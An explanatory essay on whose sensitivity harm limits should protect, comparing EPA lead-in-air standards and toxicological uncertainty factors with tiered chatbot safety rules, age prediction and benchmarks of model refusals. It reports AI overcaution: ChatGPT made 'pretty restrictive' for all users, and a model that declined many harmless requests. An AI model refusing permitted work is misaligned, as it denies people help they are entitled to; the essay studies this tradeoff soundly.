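# Harm Thresholds for the Most Vulnerable and for the Typical User, in Exposure Standards and AI Products

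## Whose sensitivity a limit is set for

A harm threshold, or limit, is the level of exposure or risk above which a rule forbids or restricts something. Examples are the amount of lead a government allows in outdoor air and the point at which a chatbot declines to continue a sexual story. People differ in how much of a harmful thing they can tolerate, so whoever sets a limit has to decide whose sensitivity to set it for. A limit low enough to protect sensitive people also keeps other people from things that would not have hurt them, but raising it to allow those things leaves sensitive people in danger.

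Environmental regulators have worked on this problem for decades, usually with a sensitive group such as young children in mind. AI companies came to it recently. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025), Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced separate rules for teenagers and adults. He wrote that the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and would give adults as much freedom as it could without causing harm. Regulators have much better measurements, but AI companies can set different limits for two people in the same place, which a regulator of outdoor air cannot do.

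### How people differ

A person's individual threshold is the level of exposure at which they begin to suffer harm. The idea comes from toxicology. *Distributions of Individual Susceptibility among Humans for Toxic Effects* (Hattis, Banati and Goble, 1999) starts from the view that a chemical puts stress on the body, and that an effect appears only once the stress exceeds the body's capacity to absorb it. This capacity varies from person to person, so an exposure harms only the people whose thresholds it exceeds.

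People's thresholds for harm can vary very widely. Hattis and colleagues assume that thresholds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as one would expect if many small factors multiply together. If one standard deviation on that curve is a roughly threefold change in dose, the dose that exceeds the thresholds of 95% of people is 44 times the dose that exceeds those of the most sensitive 5%. The curve fitted fairly well when Hattis and colleagues compared it with some 2,700 measurements of how people's bodies take up and clear chemicals. If anything, there were a few more people at the vulnerable end than the curve predicts, and the researchers saw no sign of an upper limit on sensitivity.

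The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines a "population threshold" as the lowest individual threshold in a population. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) says regulation usually aims to keep exposure below it, because it is often prudent to focus on the most sensitive people. But if sensitivity has no visible end point, as the finding above suggests, a regulator cannot find the lowest threshold by looking for it. In practice, rules tend to name a sensitive group, meaning people who are harmed at lower levels than most. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards*, a briefing for Congress, the Senate committee behind the US Clean Air Act of 1970 wanted air standards to protect a representative sample of a group such as people with asthma, not its single frailest member. The alternative is to set the limit for the typical user, a person of ordinary sensitivity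 near the middle of the population.

For some hazards, there may be no safe level for anyone. EPA treats substances that cause cancer this way, reasoning that a few molecular events in one cell could start a tumour. The Congressional Research Service reports that scientists have found no clear threshold for common air pollutants either. A limit on such a substance reduces harm but does not eliminate it. Regulators still have to choose whom to protect, because the same dose can carry a higher risk for some people than for others.

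### Three designs and a worked example

Broadly, a limit can be set to suit the sensitive group, to suit the typical person, or to differ between groups. An invented example shows the drawbacks of each approach.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 50 are harmed by any exposure above 10 units, and the other 950 only by exposure above 100. Each unit up to 100 also gives the person who receives it one point of benefit. Everyone takes as much exposure as the rule allows.

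With a strict limit of 10 units for everyone, nobody suffers harm. The 50 sensitive people give up nothing they could have had safely, but the other 950 each give up 90 points, or 85,500 in total. This is over-restriction, which means withholding something from people it would not have harmed. With a loose limit of 100 units for everyone, the 950 give up nothing and all 50 sensitive people suffer harm. A split limit of 10 units for the 50 and 100 for the 950 avoids both harm and over-restriction, provided that whoever runs the scheme knows who is sensitive.

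Usually nobody knows for certain who is sensitive. Suppose 50 sensitive people and 950 typical people are sorted, with one in ten of each group misclassified. Five sensitive people are then harmed under the loose limit, and 95 typical people lose 90 points each under the strict one. Classifying more people as sensitive might reduce the number of sensitive people missed to one, but place 285 typical people under the strict limit.

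| Design | People who suffer harm | People who lose a safe benefit | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit for all (10 units) | 0 | 950 | 85,500 |
| Loose limit for all (100 units) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Split limit, perfect sorting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split limit, one mistake in ten | 5 | 95 | 8,550 |
| Split limit, suspicious sorting | 1 | 285 | 25,650 |

So sorting mistakes bring back both harm to sensitive people and lost benefits for everyone else. Even a sorter that is right nine times out of ten puts 140 people under the strict limit, 95 of whom do not need it. About two thirds of the people it restricts are typical, because typical people outnumber sensitive ones by nineteen to one.

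The best design depends on how bad the harm is compared with the loss. If a typical person's lost 90 points count as one loss, the strict limit for all is better than the loose one when harm to a single person outweighs 19 losses. The split limit with one mistake in ten is better than both when the harm is equivalent to between about two and 171 losses, and this wide range is its main attraction. A death, though, may well outweigh 171 lost conveniences, in which case the strict limit for all is best, even though it restricts 950 people who were never at risk.

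ChatGPT has already operated under something close to a strict limit for all users. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had made it "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many users who had no such problems (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). He didn't say how many users were affected or by how much, and his account is an interested one, since he was announcing a looser policy at the time.

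The example simplifies in at least two ways. It leaves out the burden of sorting people, which for an AI product may include having to show an identity document. Altman concedes that this is a privacy compromise for adults. The example also assumes that the scheme sorts people by sensitivity, but real schemes sort by something easier to observe, such as age. If 20 of the 50 sensitive people are adults, a scheme that reads every birth date correctly would still put those 20 under the loose limit, and all 20 would be harmed.

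### What "level" means

The level set for a pollutant is a physical quantity, such as the amount of a substance in a cubic metre of air or the daily dose per kilogram of body weight. EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2016) describes the US standard for lead in outdoor air as a protection for children and other at-risk groups. The Mercatus Center's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* gives the level as 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre over a rolling three months. If a regulator halves such a number or divides it by ten, it is clear what the new limit permits.

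For a chatbot, the level is how explicit, risky or intimate an answer may be. There is no agreed unit for this, so companies write the limit in words, one category at a time. Under the rules Altman set out, ChatGPT should give flirtatious talk to an adult who asks for it, but not to a teenager. It can help an adult write a short story that depicts a suicide, but with a teenager it should avoid discussing suicide even in fiction. Answers within one category can be roughly ranked from mild to strong. It is much less clear how to rank a flirtatious reply against a fictional suicide, and a tenth of a flirtatious reply is not a meaningful quantity. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman compared the protections for younger users to those around R-rated films. The comparison fits, including in its limitation, because a film rating assigns a class and does not measure how much stronger one film is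 than another.

In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) test whether language models avoid answers that are safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. One example is telling a user how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous. The answer is harmless to most people but could worsen the state of someone with depression. The researchers wrote 157 user profiles, mostly medical conditions and criminal records, and gave 18 language models a profile together with a request. A model's safety score is the share of requests it refuses when the request is dangerous for the person in the profile. Its helpfulness score is the share it fulfils when a similar request comes with a harmless profile, such as that of a healthy adult.

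The average safety score was 18.6%. The safest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 63.8% but fulfilled only 69.5% of the harmless requests. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 91.8% of them but refused only 7.4% of the dangerous ones. These models are all old now, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. Pairing the two scores is more useful, because it shows both downsides from the worked example. The results also suggest that knowing who is asking is not enough to produce the right answer, since every model was given the user's profile.

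*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used a seven-point scale instead. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge then rated answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first as if for a generic user and then for each client. Answers that scored 5, or "safe", for the generic user scored 5 to 6 for clients of low vulnerability and 3, "somewhat unsafe", for those of high vulnerability. In a second experiment, adding the personal details that users thought they would be likely to mention did not close the gap, so waiting for sensitive people to identify themselves is a weak substitute for sorting users by vulnerability.

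Kempermann and colleagues warn that these numbers depend on the judge's instructions, the rating scale and the choice of judging model, and they did no large-scale validation of the ratings against human experts. They put more trust in the direction of the difference, which was the same for all three models and both subjects. A refusal rate of 18.6% also cannot be converted into a score out of seven. Both studies rate one answer at a time, whereas the lead standard covers three months of breathing, and neither study measures what three months of intimate conversation might do.

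### Exposure standards and teen modes

Chemical regulators commonly start from a dose at which a study found no harm and divide it by uncertainty factors, which allow for people or effects the study did not cover. The result is called a reference dose. The National Academies' *Definitions of Selected Terms* gives EPA's definition of it as an estimate of the daily dose that is likely to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime for a population that includes sensitive groups. The same strict limit applies to everyone, partly out of caution and partly because neighbours share air and mains water, so regulators can seldom set a separate limit for each person.

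An AI product can have tiers, which are sets of rules that apply only to one group of users. A teen mode is the stricter tier, for users whom the company knows or estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the company's current version, which covers anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 and anyone whom its software judges to be under 18. The software uses age prediction, which estimates a user's age from behaviour and account data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026) lists the signals it uses, which include how old the account is and the hours when its owner uses it. Age verification checks a user's age against an identity document, a selfie or similar proof.

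Age prediction can mistakenly treat a user under 18 as an adult or place an adult in teen mode. An account goes into teen mode when the estimated probability that its user is under 18 exceeds a cut-off, so the choice of cut-off affects how often each error occurs. Altman wrote that OpenAI would default to the under-18 experience when in doubt, which means misclassifying more adults to miss fewer teens. Some adults placed in teen mode have since complained, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

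The technology writer Mike Elgan objects to the split itself. His *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) argues that by launching a teen version, OpenAI has admitted that it serves harmful features to adults and could switch them off. In the example, this amounts to denying that the 950 are safe up to 100 units. If adults do tolerate more, giving them a looser tier doesn't admit that it harms them. The objection is stronger for adults like the vulnerable clients in the study by Kempermann and colleagues, because an age check doesn't detect their troubles, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

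The looser tier is also stricter than OpenAI once promised. Altman had said that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT, but in 2026 the company put that plan on indefinite hold, as Thubron reported in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*.

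## Choosing the group a limit must protect

A statute usually describes the people to be protected, and the agency works out who belongs to that group and how low a limit they need. Setting the limit therefore involves choosing both a group and which member of that group to base the limit on. A limit that protects the average person with asthma may still be too high for the frailest one.

### How the law names the group

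The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to set limits for common pollutants that are "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety", but that wording doesn't specify a group to protect. The aim of protecting a representative sample of a sensitive group comes from the Senate committee's 1970 report on the bill, which EPA quotes in a footnote to its 2008 lead standard. The committee asked for limits to be set at the highest pollution level that would still protect the health of any such group.

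The margin of safety allows for inconclusive studies and for hazards that nobody has found yet. It does not require EPA to remove all risk. In Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001), the Supreme Court read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary. It also held that EPA may not consider cost when setting these limits, even if compliance costs might themselves harm people's health.

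The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, itself defines the groups EPA must consider. Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, EPA has had to determine whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk to any relevant "potentially exposed or susceptible subpopulation". Such a group is at greater risk than the general population because its members are either more susceptible or more exposed. The Act's examples are infants, children, pregnant women, workers and the elderly. Workers can qualify because of their exposure alone, even if they are no more susceptible than other people. EPA must ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, but it considers cost when choosing how to control the risk.

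By default, EU consumer law judges commercial practices by their effect on the typical person. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort the economic decisions of the average consumer. The EU's Court of Justice describes this person as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Gut Springenheide (1998), one of the cases behind that description, concerned whether a label about the cereals in hens' feed misled egg buyers. Because the average consumer is a legal rather than a statistical standard, a judge can decide how such a person would react without commissioning a survey. An advertisement that would fool only unusually credulous people is generally lawful.

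Courts judge a practice by its effect on the average member of a vulnerable group, rather than the average consumer, if it is likely to distort only that group's decisions and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The group must be clearly identifiable, and its members must be particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Courts also use the average member of a group as the standard when a trader aims a practice at that group, such as children. A vulnerable person who belongs to no identifiable group gets only the protection designed for the average consumer. A company that uses age prediction on its own customers would probably struggle to argue that it could not foresee teenagers among them.

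EU law protects sensitive people when someone can identify them in advance, whereas the Clean Air Act protects them by default. Both base that protection on a typical member of the sensitive group, not the frailest.

### The 1978 lead standard

EPA has set a limit for lead in outdoor air twice, thirty years apart, and published its calculations both times. In *National Primary and Secondary Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (1978), it first chose children aged 1 to 5 as the sensitive group, because lead harms them at lower levels than it harms adults and they may also take in more of it by playing in contaminated places. Commenters on the draft pointed out that some children face a higher risk because of their genes, their diet or living in a city. EPA agreed but had no data to estimate a separate threshold for them. It also suspected that pregnant women and fetuses might be especially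 sensitive, but had too little evidence to tell.

EPA next chose a ceiling for the lead in an individual child's blood. Lead interferes with the production of haem, the part of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Tests could detect the first signs of this at 15 to 20 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Symptoms of anaemia appeared at about 40 and damage to the nervous system at about 50. EPA set the ceiling at 30, also the level the federal Center for Disease Control used to screen children for lead poisoning.

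Children who breathe the same air end up with different amounts of lead in their blood, so EPA also had to decide what share of them to keep below 30. It chose 99.5%, partly because of the high-risk children it could not study separately. Blood lead follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as individual thresholds do in the work of Hattis and colleagues. EPA assumed one standard deviation on this curve was a factor of 1.3, so 99.5% of children would stay below 30 if the average (strictly, the geometric mean) was 15.

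Much of that lead came from food, water, paint and other sources that an air standard does not control. EPA attributed 12 of the 15 micrograms to them, which left 3 for air. Studies of adults and of children near a smelter suggested that each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air added about 2 micrograms to each decilitre of blood. The rest is simple:

- 15 − 12 = 3 micrograms per decilitre of blood from air
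- 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air

The result depends heavily on the factor of 1.3. Studies gave a range from 1.3 to 1.5, and recent data from New York City pointed to 1.4 or 1.5. EPA took the lowest value because it thought measurement error explained some of the spread. It acknowledged that with a factor of 1.5, more than 4% of children would exceed the ceiling. If EPA had kept its 99.5% target but used 1.4, the average would have had to fall to about 12.6 and the air limit to about 0.3, a fifth of the actual standard. With 1.5, the average would have had to be about 10.6. That is less than the 12 micrograms attributed to other sources, so even air with no lead in it would not have met the target.

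The figure of 12 was optimistic too. In most of the studies EPA reviewed, children averaged more than 25 micrograms per decilitre, and EPA believed that food, paint and other non-air sources alone might put many groups of children above 15. It kept the lower figure because a higher one would have led to an extremely strict air limit without reducing lead from its main source. The 99.5% therefore applies to children with less lead in their homes and food than many real children had at the time. Even on EPA's assumptions, the remaining 0.5% came to about 100,000 of the country's 20 million young children.

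Of the 29 companies and trade bodies that commented on the limit, 25 opposed it and 20 wanted it raised to 5.0. The Lead Industries Association and a lead producer, St. Joe Minerals, then sued. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the standard in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (Wright, 1980). St. Joe argued that a proper margin of safety should account for what the limit would cost and whether plants could meet it. The court found that Congress had deliberately left out both considerations, and it told the company to take its complaint to Congress.

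The Association argued that Congress had allowed EPA to protect people only from clearly harmful effects. It called early changes in the blood "subclinical", meaning that a test can find them before the patient has symptoms. Wright answered that Congress wanted EPA to err on the side of caution, and that waiting for doctors to agree would defeat the purpose of a margin of safety. The Association did not contest the choice of young children, the 99.5% target or the figure of 12, so the court did not have to rule on whether EPA had chosen the right group or the right share of it.

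### The 2008 lead standard

By 2008 the old method no longer worked. Researchers had found effects on children's thinking at blood levels below 10 micrograms per decilitre, and EPA concluded that there was no known safe level. Without a safe ceiling, EPA could not work out how many children to keep below it. It estimated instead how many IQ points children would lose to lead from the air:

- IQ points lost = air level × air-to-blood ratio × points lost per microgram per decilitre

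For the last term, EPA used the four analyses in which children's blood lead was closest to that of American children at the time. The estimated losses ranged from 1.56 to 2.94 points per microgram per decilitre, with a median of 1.75. The air-to-blood ratio had risen a good deal since 1978. EPA now considered ratios from 1:5 to 1:10 reasonable and used 1:7, which means that each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air adds 7 micrograms per decilitre of blood. Ratios tend to be higher when air lead is low, and in studies that include more of the routes from air to blood, such as dust that children swallow.

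EPA also needed a figure for the loss. Its scientific advisers had called a loss of 1 to 2 points across a population highly significant and said the standard should prevent it. EPA settled on 2, on the grounds that a range would leave its intention unclear and that the evidence was too uncertain for anything finer than a whole number. Rearranging the formula gives:

- 2 ÷ (1.75 × 7) = 2 ÷ 12.25 ≈ 0.16 micrograms per cubic metre

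The agency used the median of 1.75 to compare the loss that each of a list of round levels would imply, instead of solving the equation in this way.

| Air limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | IQ points lost at 1:10 | At 1:7 | At 1:5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.15 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With the central ratio, 0.15 was the highest level on the list that kept the loss below 2 points. EPA judged that a higher limit would not protect children enough and that a lower one would be stricter than the law required. It also conceded that no "bright line" in the evidence pointed to a single number. Combining the lowest slope with the lowest ratio would allow a limit of about 0.26, and combining the highest of each would require about 0.07. Capping the loss at 1 point instead of 2 would have halved the limit to 0.08.

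EPA insisted that 2 points was an input to the calculation and not a loss it considered acceptable, since ideally children would lose nothing. That is a fair description of its intent, but raising the figure in the formula loosens the limit in exact proportion, just as accepting a larger loss would.

### The average child within the sensitive group

The 2 points are the average loss among children who breathe air at the limit, mostly those who live near smelters and similar sources. Some of these children lose more, but EPA said it could not produce reliable estimates for the worst affected.

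The two standards differ in both of the choices described at the start. In 1978 EPA tried to protect 99.5% of a broad group, all young children. In 2008 it used the average for a much narrower group, young children with the most exposure to lead from the air. The newer limit is ten times stricter, but much like the EU's exception, it is set for a typical member of the group it protects.

EPA argued in its defence that few American children live near such sources, so the average child in this group already has a higher loss than the great majority of children nationally. It added that air in places that comply will be below the limit most of the time, because no three-month average may exceed it. Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern exposure, so they apply less well to a child who lives near a smelter and also absorbs unusually large amounts of lead. If the average loss is 2 points,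 and the lead children take up from the same air varies by the factor of 1.5 that EPA considered in 1978, more than one in ten children at the limit would lose more than 3 points. This would be true even if a microgram in the blood did the same damage to each child.

National averages can also hide higher exposures in some groups. HealthDay's *Blood Lead Levels Declining Among U.S. Children* (2026) reports on a study by Mary Jean Brown and colleagues, which found that average blood lead in young children was still falling in 2021 to 2023. State figures showed disparities by place, race and ethnicity, and Brown warned that too many children still face higher exposures locally.

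Regulators obtain a reference dose by dividing a dose by uncertainty factors, but neither standard was set this way. In 2008 EPA said it had built the margin of safety into its separate choices, such as the averaging period and the ratio.

### The 2010 ruling and the standard today

A trade group of battery recyclers and Doe Run, a lead company, challenged the new limit before the same appeals court. They argued that it was stricter than necessary to protect the population of young American children as a whole. The court ruled against them in *Coalition of Battery Recyclers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2010), replying that the Act allows EPA to protect sensitive subgroups. It relied on its own 1998 ruling that if a pollutant harms sensitive citizens such as children, EPA must tighten the standard for the entire country.

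The companies also pointed out that an IQ test has an error of 3 to 4 points, so nobody could detect a loss of 2 points in one child. The court said this confused the risk to an individual with the risk to a population. The distribution of IQ scores, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, supports the court. If a population's average falls to 98, the share of people scoring above 130 falls from about 23 in 1,000 to 16, and the share scoring below 70 rises from 23 to 31. These changes are easy to see across a large population.

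As in 1980, the judges considered only whether EPA had acted reasonably on the evidence, not whether 0.15 was the best number. EPA had declined advice to reduce the loss further, and the court said that any failure to explain why would not help companies that wanted a looser limit.

The 0.15 standard, set in 2008, still applies in October 2026. The Clean Air Act calls for a review every five years, but EPA completed the last one in 2016, when it left the level unchanged. *Lead (Pb) Air Quality Standards*, which EPA updated in March 2026, lists another review as under way. EPA's *Lead (Pb) Standards* dates the scientific assessment for that review to January 2024, and EPA had listed no proposed rule by February 2026. EPA's lead commitments for the 2026 fiscal year, updated on 5 October, include a rule for smelters that recycle lead but no change to the air standard. In April, EPA proposed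 to declare that the Canton area of Ohio now meets the standard, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Backs Ohio's Plan to Clean Up Canton Air Quality* (2026).

Other limits under the Act have faced more pressure. According to a statement by health and environmental groups in Orlando Advocate's *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard*, EPA tightened the limit on fine particles in 2024, then stopped defending it and asked the appeals court to strike it down. The court upheld it in June 2026.

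### Arguments about whom to protect

The case for protecting the most sensitive people is very strong for lead in air. A child near a smelter did not choose to breathe the lead and gains little from it. When one party imposes a risk on another, it seems wrong to excuse the harm on the grounds that most people would have been fine.

The argument that people should be protected from imposed risks applies to everybody, not only the most sensitive, but a limit set for the typical person leaves some people unprotected. The argument weakens when people choose the exposure. An adult who opens a chatbot has made a choice in a way that a child breathing polluted air has not. Nobody chooses to be unusually sensitive, though, and a thirteen-year-old's choice counts for less than an adult's.

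Sensitive people often cannot leave. A family with little money may be unable to move away from a smelter, and a two-year-old cannot move alone. Helping a few families move would sometimes be cheaper than cleaning the air for everyone, but it requires the people at risk to rearrange their lives so that someone else can go on polluting. This approach can also turn into exclusion, as in the Johnson Controls case, where an employer barred fertile women from jobs that involved lead. It also depends on finding the sensitive people. In 1978, EPA knew that some children were at high risk but could not identify them.

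How long the harm lasts also matters. A child who loses IQ points at the age of three may never get them back, whereas a company that spends too much on filters can usually recover. This is a good reason to lean towards caution when the evidence is uncertain. The objection is that economic losses can last too. If a plant closes, its workers may lose their income and eventually their health. Opponents of strict air limits made a version of this argument to the Supreme Court in Whitman. The Court held that the Clean Air Act does not let EPA consider it, but did not decide whether the argument is right.

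Cost is also the main argument for setting limits to suit the typical person. St. Joe predicted disaster for the lead industry in 1980. The Senate committee had already said that health mattered more than whether plants could meet the limits quickly, and accepted that some might have to close. It expected strict limits to push companies to invent better controls. Under the Act, states can consider cost when they decide how to meet a limit. That is a sensible division of labour, but it works only if the limit can be met at some price; otherwise, ignoring cost when setting the limit just delays the argument about it.

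A strict limit can also take away something that people value. This matters little for lead, which Wright describes as having no known useful function in the body. The burden of a lead limit falls on companies and their customers. The loss matters much more for speech, advertising and conversation, where the typical person loses the very thing being restricted. That helps to explain why EU consumer law starts from the average consumer, and why US obscenity law refers to an average person. The usual reply is that a small loss to many people should not outweigh a serious injury to a few. This is persuasive when the losses are small, but how small they are is a factual question, and the Clean Air Act does not allow EPA to consider it.

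The last argument for setting limits for the typical person is that protecting the most sensitive has no natural stopping point. However low the limit, there may be someone more sensitive still, so a regulator who follows the principle consistently ends up at zero. Lawmakers and agencies have stopped earlier by convention. The Senate committee stopped at a representative sample, and EPA stopped at 99.5% of children in 1978 and at the average child near a source of lead in 2008. A critic can fairly call these stopping points arbitrary, since the children outside the 99.5% have the same claim to protection as those inside it. But the middle of the population is not a natural stopping point either, and a limit that is only just safe for a person there harms roughly half of everyone else.

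## Turning differences in sensitivity into a number

EPA based both lead standards on measurements of children. For most chemicals it has no such measurements, and the best evidence is often a study of rats. Regulators divide a dose from that study by uncertainty factors, usually 10 or about 3 each, to get a reference dose. One factor covers the differences between people, and its size largely determines how many sensitive people the limit protects.

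### From a study to a reference dose

A chemical may slow growth at one dose and damage the liver only at a higher one. EPA picks the effect that appears at the lowest dose, assuming that preventing it will prevent the others. If researchers have tested several species and none is clearly the best stand-in for humans, EPA uses the most sensitive one.

The traditional starting dose is the highest one in the study at which researchers saw no significant harm. In its 1993 paper, EPA shows the method with an invented 90-day study of rats. At 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the rats gained 2% less weight than untreated rats, which EPA counts as harmless. At 25 milligrams they gained 20% less and developed fatty livers. The starting dose is therefore 5, and EPA divides it by three factors:

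- 10 for differences among people
- 10 for differences between animals and people
- 10 because 90 days is much shorter than a lifetime

These multiply to 1,000. EPA lowers the total to 800 in this example because each group contained 250 rats, an unusually large number.

- Reference dose = starting dose ÷ total uncertainty factor
- 5 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.006 milligrams per kilogram per day

If 25 milligrams had been the lowest dose tested, EPA would have had no harmless dose to start from. It would have divided 25 by the same factors and by another 10, which gives about 0.003 milligrams.

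With this method, weak research tends to produce a higher starting dose and a looser limit, because a small study can miss harm that a large one would detect. The starting dose also depends on which doses the researchers tested. Many assessments now use a benchmark dose instead. The assessor fits a curve to all the results, chooses a small amount of harm, such as an effect in 10% of the animals, and finds the dose that causes it. The usual starting dose is the lower end of the range of doses that fit the data. A small study leaves a wider range, so it leads to a stricter limit. EPA (2023) lists the benchmark dose beside the older starting doses in a factsheet on GenX, a group of industrial chemicals used to make non-stick and other plastics.

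The factors date to 1954, when Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a hundredfold margin. EPA concedes that the original choice "appears to have been rather arbitrary", though it says later analysis lent the factors some support. It also considers the resulting reference dose uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten. Staying below that dose doesn't guarantee safety, though slightly exceeding it may do no harm.

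### When data replace the defaults

Small animals generally clear chemicals faster for their weight than large ones, so the same dose per kilogram tends to affect a person more than a rat. EPA guidance from 2011 corrects for this by scaling doses to body weight raised to the power of three quarters. For a 250-gram rat and a 70-kilogram person, this reduces the dose per kilogram to about 24% of its original value, so 5 milligrams per kilogram in the rat becomes about 1.2 in the person. EPA then divides the result by 3 instead of 10 to allow for differences that body size doesn't explain.

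Toxicologists also split the factor of 10 for differences among people into two equal parts of about 3.16, the square root of 10. One part covers how the body absorbs a substance, breaks it down and gets rid of it. The other covers how strongly the body responds to the amount that reaches its organs. For example, a person with weak kidneys may end up with more of a contaminant in their blood than someone else who drinks the same water, and even when two people have the same amount in their blood, only one may fall ill. The International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), which the World Health Organization (WHO) helps to run, adopted this split in 1994. An assessor who has measured one kind of variation can replace that part and leave the other at 3.16.

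EPA did this in 2004 for boron, which reduces the weight of rat fetuses. The body gets rid of boron through the kidneys, so EPA used measurements of how fast pregnant women's kidneys filter blood. These supported a factor of 2.0 in place of 3.16 for differences in how women handle boron. The equivalent factor between rats and women came out at 3.3. With nothing better for differences in response, EPA kept 3.16 both between species and among people:

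- 3.3 × 3.16 × 2.0 × 3.16 ≈ 66
- 10.3 ÷ 66 ≈ 0.16 milligrams per kilogram per day, which EPA rounded to 0.2

The default total of 100 would have given 0.1. Weaker evidence can also justify a smaller factor. According to FEMA, the US disaster agency, assessors conventionally use 10 when they have no data on how much people's sensitivity to a pollutant varies, and may use 3 when they know it varies little. If researchers have studied sensitive people directly, the factor can fall to 1, as it did for fluoride's effect on teeth.

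Data could also raise a factor, since some people may clear a substance five times more slowly than average. But a chemical's manufacturer has more reason to pay for research that might lower the factor.

In 1993, the National Research Council (NRC), part of the National Academies, warned that pesticide rules took too little account of the young. Congress added another default for pesticides in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which requires an additional tenfold margin for infants and children to allow for harm before and after birth and for gaps in the data. EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for them. Multiplying the usual hundredfold margin by the full additional tenfold margin gives a total margin of 1,000.

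The Act therefore starts from the strict limit and requires evidence before anyone loosens it. EPA has often found that evidence sufficient. Olga Naidenko of the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, reviewed EPA's pesticide assessments from 2011 to 2019 and found that the agency had seldom kept the full factor for pesticides other than organophosphates, a family of insecticides. EPA may have had good data on most pesticides, or it may have been too easily satisfied. We can't tell which from the count alone.

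### How many people a factor of ten leaves out

Suppose individual thresholds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as Hattis and colleagues assume. The curve has a median, the threshold of the person in the middle, and a geometric standard deviation (GSD), which measures the spread. With a GSD of 2, about two thirds of people have thresholds between half the median and twice the median. If the limit lies a factor F below the median, the share of people with thresholds below the limit is:

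- Share left unprotected = Φ(−ln F ÷ ln GSD)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. For F = 10 and a GSD of 2, the calculation is −2.303 ÷ 0.693 = −3.32. About 0.045% of the distribution lies below that point, or 450 people in a million. With a GSD of 3, the result is −2.10, and the share rises to about 18,000 people in a million.

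| Spread of thresholds (GSD) | Unprotected per million, limit 3 times below the median | 10 times below | 30 times below | 100 times below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56,000 | 450 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| 3 | 159,000 | 18,000 | 980 | 14 |
| 4 | 214,000 | 48,000 | 7,100 | 450 |

The same factor of 10 leaves forty times as many people unprotected at a GSD of 3 as at a GSD of 2. "Unprotected" means that a person would be harmed by exposure at the limit, though most people's exposure may be well below it. The formula also starts from the median threshold, but a starting dose that harmed nobody in a study may already be below the median. Dividing that dose by 10 would then put the limit more than 10 times below the median.

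Splitting the factor of 10 into two parts of 3.16 also implies a spread. If each part is just large enough to protect 99% of people from one kind of variation, and the two kinds are unrelated, the combined GSD is almost exactly 2. A factor of 10 then leaves about 500 people in a million unprotected. The full factor protects more than 99% of people because few are both unusually slow to clear a substance and unusually sensitive to it.

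### Evidence on whether ten is enough

For most chemicals, nobody has measured how much sensitivity varies between people. In 2002 Michael Dourson, Gail Charnley and Robert Scheuplein reviewed comparisons of adults with newborns, older children and people with severe disease. They concluded that a factor of 10 protects between 60% and 100% of people, with the estimate near 100% in larger studies that included sensitive people. On this view, the ordinary factor already covers most children. Dourson had a stake in the question because he co-wrote the 1983 analysis that EPA cites in support of the factors. "Near 100%" is also too vague to settle much, because it could mean that 450 people in a million are unprotected or that 18,000 are.

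Newborns are a plausible exception. Gary Ginsberg and colleagues (2002) used published drug studies to compare how quickly children and adults clear medicines. Newborns typically took three to nine times as long as adults, a difference that can far exceed the factor of 3.16 allowed for variation in how bodies handle a substance. The gap had largely closed by the age of two to six months. Data on medicines are convenient because doctors already measure them in babies' blood, but pollutants may behave differently.

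IPCS published a more explicit method in 2014. Assessors replace each fixed factor with a range of plausible values, then estimate the dose at which no more than a chosen share of people suffer a chosen amount of harm. Using data that Hattis and others had compiled, IPCS estimated the factor needed to get from the median person to the most sensitive 1%. The central estimate was 9.7, with a 90% range from about 2 to 42. So a factor of 10 would protect 99% of people from only about half of all chemicals. To be 95% sure of protecting 99% of people, an assessor would have to divide the median person's dose by about 42.

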